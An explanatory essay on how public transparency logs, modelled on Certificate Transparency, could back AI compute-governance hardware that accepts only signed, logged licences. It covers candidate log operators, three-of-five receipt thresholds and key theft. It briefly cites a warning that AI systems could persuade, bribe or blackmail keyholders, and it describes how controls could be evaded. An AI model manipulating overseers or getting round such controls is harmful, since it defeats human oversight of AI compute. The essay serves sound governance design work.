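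MTC mirrors should be the easiest to remove. Chrome will publish a list of the CAs and mirrors it recognises, like its current log list. It could announce a week in advance that it was dropping a mirror, and every seven-day certificate with that mirror's cosignature would have expired by then. When Google retires a CT log, some affected certificates may have months left. A CA's own log is harder to remove, because a browser that rejects it also rejects the CA's MTCs, at least until the CA has a new log that the browser accepts. Browser makers may be slower to do this to a CA that issues half the web's certificates than they have been to retire a single shard.

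Google's own logs are partly an exception in both CT and the MTC plan, since only Google can make Chrome reject them. Apple can still remove them from its list. Few site owners would accept certificates that fail on iPhones, so removal by Apple would affect Google's logs well beyond Apple's devices.

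## Who could credibly operate logs for AI enforcement hardware?

Several researchers have proposed AI enforcement hardware, chips that would run a program only with a valid proof or a signed approval. Anyone who can sign approvals could also sign one in secret, much as a CA could issue a secret certificate before CT. If the chips also required receipts from public logs, other people could see every approval the chips accept.

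The hardware does not exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the design with the most detailed plans as conceptual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, finds that licensing hardware still needs research before it can withstand determined attackers. Some of the parts are already on the market, though. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has keys fused into it at the factory and checks its firmware's signature when it starts.

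### Proofs, rules and licences

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose chips that check mathematical proofs. Each program would carry a formal proof that running it satisfies a specification, and the chip would refuse any program without one. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and one checker they cite takes only 300 lines of code. An AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof without anybody having to trust the AI. The hardware would enforce rules called "provable contracts", and further rules called "meta-contracts" would govern how people change them, for instance by vote.

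*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) bases safety guarantees on a world model that describes the AI system's surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model or the specification is wrong, a program can have a valid proof and still be dangerous. Somebody would have to approve the world model and the specification, and those approvals would be worth logging.

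*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) relies more on signatures. Its design, FlexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that can inspect everything going in and out. This processor could prove claims about how the owner has used the AI chip, such as how much computation went into training a model. It could also enforce rules, and block the AI chip if the owner does not install updates or obtain licences.

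In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne describe updates that several parties would have to sign. The guarantee processor would hold a list of *n* public keys and accept an update only with valid signatures from *k* of them. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they assume that the keys would belong to major states or groups of states.

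Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a simpler device. Thousands of small circuits, spread across the chip, would each do the following:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner.
2. An authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the chip, and adds to its usage allowance.
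4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie does not specify who the authority would be, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement.

Two other documents also describe controls that depend on signatures. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence with an expiry date and a limit on computation, and treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require AI chips in high-security facilities to check a signature on all code they execute, to protect an organisation's models from theft.

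Across these proposals, a log might have to record four kinds of approval:

| Approval | Possible signers | When |
|---|---|---|
| New rules or firmware | All major states, or a large majority | About every three months |
| Extension of the current rules | One state, or a majority | When states cannot agree on new rules |
| Operating licence | A regulator, one government or several | Every few days to every few months |
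| A particular training run | One or more authorities | Before each run |

### What a public log would add

Suppose states A, B and C must all sign new rules, but any one of them can extend the old ones. New evidence of danger leads all three to sign stricter rules. State A then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and keeps using them in some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie describe this form of cheating and point out that the devices could not detect that stricter rules existed. They suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having devices report which rules they are running, or keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign contradictory rules.

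A public log would be another defence. If every device required log receipts as well as signatures, state A could not use the extension without publishing it, so B and C could respond.

A log could also help to prove that a licence does not exist. Petrie and colleagues note that a state could show anyone a licence it had issued, but would find it harder to show that it had never issued one. This would matter if a government said it had lost a shipment of chips and its rivals suspected a secret data centre. Petrie and Aarne think that proving the absence of a signature would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key. If the chips accepted only logged licences, the rivals could search the logs instead. The government might still have signed an unlogged licence, but the chips would reject it. Anyone who stole a signing key would also have to log every false licence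 for the chips to accept it, which would alert the key's owner.

All this assumes that most of the logs are honest, since enough dishonest operators could issue receipts for entries they hide. A log adds little when every interested state has to sign an approval, because each state already knows about it. It would be most useful for approvals that one government or a majority can give, and for people outside those governments. Separately, readers of the log might not recognise a harmful approval, and it would be difficult to log approvals that states want to keep secret.

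Petrie and colleagues discuss many possible signers but name no log operators. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof checks and voting rules. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a registry of chips, factories and data centres, not approvals. Any view of who should run a log of approvals is therefore an inference, and CT's record is the best available evidence.

### How approvals differ from certificates

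A log of approvals could be tiny. If 500 data centres each needed one licence a month, it would gain 6,000 entries a year, whereas DigiCert's Yeti2025 held 1.25 billion certificates. But this depends on what counts as an entry. Petrie gives the example of a million chips with a thousand circuits each, every circuit needing two licences a day. That makes two billion licences a day, more than Yeti2025 held in total. (Over five years it comes to 3.65 trillion, a tenth of the figure in his footnote.)

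The log would have to record decisions instead, such as permission for one data centre to use 10,000 named chips in June. A chip would check the receipts for that decision and accept daily licences only while the permission lasted. Petrie's circuits are designed to check licence signatures, so they would need extra logic to do this, unless a guarantee processor did it for them.

A small log should rarely be overloaded. It could also refuse anything that the authorised signers had not signed, so strangers could not flood it with copies the way they flooded Aviator and Tuscolo2026h2. But small logs can fail too, as GDCA's and Venafi's did.

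A state that changes its rules every three months can also wait an hour for a log to add each approval, whereas a CA wants its SCT within seconds. Devices could therefore require an inclusion proof and a signed tree head, as Go's software does, instead of accepting a promise to log the approval later. That would rule out the broken promises behind many of CT's failures.

In other ways, running logs for AI enforcement hardware is harder than running CT logs. CT's known failures were mostly accidents, whereas the designers of this hardware expect attacks by states. A government could order an operator on its territory to hide an entry or hand over a key. Chrome's two-operator rule would not help if the same government could pressure both companies. At least four of the eight CT operators (Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt) are American. A chip in a sealed data centre also cannot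 compare tree heads with the outside world, so a log could show it a tree that nobody else sees.

Browsers receive new log lists over the internet, and Chrome stops enforcing CT if it has had no update for 70 days. A chip cannot follow the same rule, because its owner could switch off enforcement by disconnecting it. Petrie would protect the keys for checking licences from tampering by putting them in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. But if the logs' keys were stored the same way, a chip would depend on those logs for life.

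Finally, no company has the position in AI hardware that Google and Apple have on the web. Google and Apple can drop a log because they control the software that checks its receipts, and they have users to protect. A chipmaker controls its chips' firmware, but its customers are the firms that the approvals are supposed to restrain.

### What an operator would need

An operator should be independent of the signers. Otherwise a signer could hide its own approvals, just as a CA that runs its own log today needs only one dishonest partner to hide a certificate. The operator should also be independent of AI developers and data-centre owners, who could profit from a hidden approval. The logs' suppliers matter too, since separate operators can depend on one company's network, as Sectigo and Cloudflare do.

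An operator would need staff who know the system and respond at any hour. DigiCert's unanswered alerts in March 2025 showed that having engineers is not enough if they do not know the log software. If a log is rarely used, a fault could remain hidden until somebody urgently needs a receipt. Regular test entries, like Google's test certificates, would reveal the fault earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people who hold dangerous powers, so no employee should be able to use the log's key alone.

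Hosting would be cheap. Geomys budgeted $10,350 a year for Tuscolo, which handles far more entries than these logs would. Staff would cost much more, at $1 million a year per log for five engineers at an assumed $200,000 each. Five such logs would cost $5 million a year, or $5 per chip each year if they served a million chips. A levy on chip sales could cover this if the money went into a fund that chipmakers could not withdraw from. The fund should last as long as the chips, so that no log has to close early to save money, as Oak did.

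The system around the operator must also let devices learn a log's new key, because a log with a stolen key is useless without a new one. Somebody other than the operator must be able to remove the log, or outsiders will doubt the decision, as they did when Google judged its own log, Aviator.

### Six kinds of candidate

The table gives a rough judgement of the candidates on the requirements that depend on the operator:

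| Candidate | Independent of signers? | Independent of regulated firms? | Suitable staff? | Lasting funds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | No, they sign firmware | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI developers | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing CT operators | Yes | Most of them | Yes, though some have very few | Varies |
| National AI institutes | Not of their own government | Yes | They would have to recruit | While their government pays |
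| An international body | Only partly | Yes | It would have to recruit | While its members pay |
| Non-profits and universities | Mostly | Depends on donors | Few | Rarely |

Chipmakers have a practical advantage as log operators because they know every device they have made, and those devices already accept firmware signed with their keys. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a chip designer's abuse of this signing authority among the problems an agreement would have to solve. A chipmaker that also ran a log could sign a secret firmware update and then issue a receipt for it.

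AI developers have the skilled engineers and money to run logs, and each has a reason to expose a rival that gets special treatment. Merkle Tree Certificates will depend on a similar rivalry among CAs. But a developer that ran a log would be recording permissions for its own work. Several developers might also agree to overlook each other's violations, or to deny receipts to a new competitor.

Existing CT operators are the only candidates that have run public logs under outside scrutiny for years. Geomys and IPng Networks are also not in the CA business, and including TrustAsia would add a Chinese operator. But the existing operators' experience is with accidents and heavy traffic, which is little evidence of whether they could resist an intelligence service. Small teams such as Tuscolo's would also need more staff.

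Google runs CT logs, designs AI chips and develops frontier models. If it also operated a log for this hardware, it would be requesting approvals, building some of the hardware that checks them, and keeping the record. Its experience would be more useful in a role that others can check, such as supplying open-source log software or serving as one of several monitors.

National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would understand what they were logging and could draw on their governments' security services for protection. The main objection is that the same governments would probably sign approvals. Placing logs in rival states could partly make up for this, since an institute has no reason to hide a rival state's secret extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for the hardware itself, in which two blocs each build a security processor and everything passes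 through both, so that other countries need only trust the blocs not to collude. A drawback of logs in rival states is that an institute would have a reason to refuse receipts to a rival during a crisis.

An international body could have a mandate from all the states involved and employ staff from rival countries who watch one another. Aarne and Petrie want such a body to oversee chip production. Yet Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG because a third party that all major powers trust is hard to find. If the same body registered chips, signed approvals and ran all the logs, nobody outside it could check its work.

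Non-profits and universities have the fewest conflicts of interest. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has run both a very large CA and recognised logs. But a research grant may end years before the chips go out of use, and the most willing donor may be an AI company, which would have a conflict of interest. A university is also subject to the laws of its own country.

No kind of candidate would be credible as the only operator. The best group of five might consist of institutes from two rival states, a non-profit, a group of universities in a third country, and a CT operator with no stake in AI. Each operator would need far less trust than a single trusted third party would, as long as the operators have different reasons to be honest. An institute could pay a company such as Geomys to run its log, but if two institutes hired the same company, their logs would no longer be independent.

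### Three receipts out of five

Suppose each device requires receipts from three of five logs, and each log is independently down 1% of the time. A device cannot get three receipts when at least three logs are down at once. The chance of this at any moment is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985,

or about one in 100,000. That adds up to roughly five minutes a year, although each log is down for more than three and a half days.

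If one organisation runs three of the five logs and all three fail together, only two logs are left and no device can get a new approval accepted. This happens 1% of the time, about a thousand times as often as with independent logs. The organisation can also supply all three receipts for an approval that it hides from everybody else. Honest operators of the other two logs could not prevent this, because they would never see the entry.

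Even letting one organisation run two logs does some harm. If the two logs fail together, the time without enough receipts rises from five minutes a year to about 2.6 hours. The organisation also needs only one accomplice to hide an approval. A shared cloud provider or a bug in software that several logs use could cause the same outages.

The number of receipts required determines how many operators it takes to hide an approval or to block one:

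| Receipts required from five logs | Logs needed to hide an approval | Logs needed to block all approvals | Time per year with too few logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Under 2 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8.6 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 18 days |

Accidental log downtime matters less while a chip's current approval is valid, because the chip does not need new receipts during that time. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, long enough to restore communications, and *Resourced Authority* would let chips work under a valid licence without contacting anyone. A three-day log outage would not disrupt a data centre that renewed a three-month approval two weeks early. However, Petrie's circuits start with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on, so they would need new licences immediately after a power cut. The chip should therefore store the longer-lasting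 approval and its receipts where a power cut cannot erase them.

If approvals lasted a long time, 8.6 hours of scattered downtime would be tolerable, and requiring receipts from four of the five logs would make secret approvals harder. But any two operators could then stop every device by refusing receipts until the devices' approvals ran out. In effect, operators whose receipts a device requires share the power that *Resourced Authority* attributes to the holder of the signing key. If two of the five logs were from the same bloc, requiring four receipts would give that bloc a veto. Requiring three of five is the most balanced choice, because it takes three operators either to hide an approval or to block one.

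### When devices outlive their logs

AI chips can outlast the logs they were built to use. Petrie's calculation assumes a chip is used for five years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chips remain useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after their successors appear. Owners can use them for less advanced work after that. DigiCert lost four CT logs between March and July 2025.

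Suppose a manufacturer builds the keys of logs A, B, C, D and E permanently into a chip in 2028, and the chip needs three receipts:

- In 2030, A closes because its funding ends. The chip now needs three of the four remaining logs, and the expected time with too few logs rises from five minutes to about five hours a year.
- In 2031, a thief copies B's key and B's operator closes the log. The chip now needs all three remaining logs, which are up together only 97% of the time. It cannot get a new approval accepted for about 11 days a year, and any one operator can block it.
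- In 2032, C closes too. Only two logs are left, so the chip stops for good when its last approval expires.

The thief is in a better position than the chip's honest owner because the chip still accepts receipts signed with B's key, although B has closed. If the thief also buys an old disk with A's key on it, a corrupt employee at D could provide the third receipt. With C's key as well, the thief would not need any working log. The thief would still need a signed approval, but could use it without publishing it.

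Operators should therefore destroy a log's key when they close the log, as Google encourages CT operators to do. But nobody can prove that no copy exists, so the chip also has to stop accepting the key. That requires a list of keys that somebody can change after the chip has left the factory.

### Who should control the list?

The power to change the list of logs is greater than the power to sign an ordinary approval, because anyone who can replace three of the five logs can hide any number of approvals. The signers should therefore not control the list alone, since they could choose logs that would omit approvals they wanted to hide. The operators should not control it alone either, because they might protect one another or keep newcomers out.

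A separate board of keyholders would be more credible. An international body would be better suited to this role than to running a log, as long as it did not also sign approvals. The keyholders could come from rival states and technical organisations, and a change could require, say, five of nine signatures. Sigstore similarly divides control of its keys among five people. Keyholders connected with a log's operator should have to abstain from votes on that log, so that no operator would judge its own log, as Google did with Aviator.

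The two blocs could instead publish separate lists, with devices accepting only logs that appear on both. Neither bloc could then add a log without the other's consent. Site owners already face a similar constraint, because their certificates must satisfy both Google's list and Apple's. But either bloc could stop every device by removing three logs, so this would work only if both depended on the same hardware and each had as much to lose as the other.

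Removing a log requires different rules from adding one. The board has to act quickly when somebody steals a key, but it can spend weeks deciding whether to admit a new log. New logs could go through a waiting period, during which the existing logs would publish the proposed change and other states could object. To keep removals from stopping the devices, the list could include reserve logs that had already been through this process. If removing a log left fewer than five, a reserve would automatically take its place.

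Removing a log might not always require a vote. If a log signed two contradictory tree heads and someone sent both to a device, the device could check them itself and drop the log. The board would still have to decide whether to remove a log for lost data or long outages.

Owners would also have to install the new list. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that state the oldest firmware version a chip may use, so an owner who refuses an update eventually cannot get a usable licence. A licence could also state a minimum version of the log list, and could be delivered on a disk to a data centre with no internet connection. Devices would need their own list, because apps that relied on Chrome's list broke when Google changed it.

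If the board could not agree, the list might expire and leave every chip unusable. For the same problem with rules, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of states extend the existing version, or have the chips fall back to basic rules that permit small-scale computing. The first option suits a log list because it doesn't change which logs count, but it would also keep a bad log in place. The second would limit how much a deadlock harms ordinary users, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early devices, and nobody could reliably fix mistakes in the fallback rules later.

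The board's own public keys would have to be permanent, or at least very hard to replace. Petrie advises using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not affect them all. Petrie also advises keeping backups in several countries, because destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. A chipmaker that could change a chip's firmware on its own could still bypass the board, because the firmware reads the list. Firmware updates should therefore require signatures from several parties and receipts from the logs already on the list.
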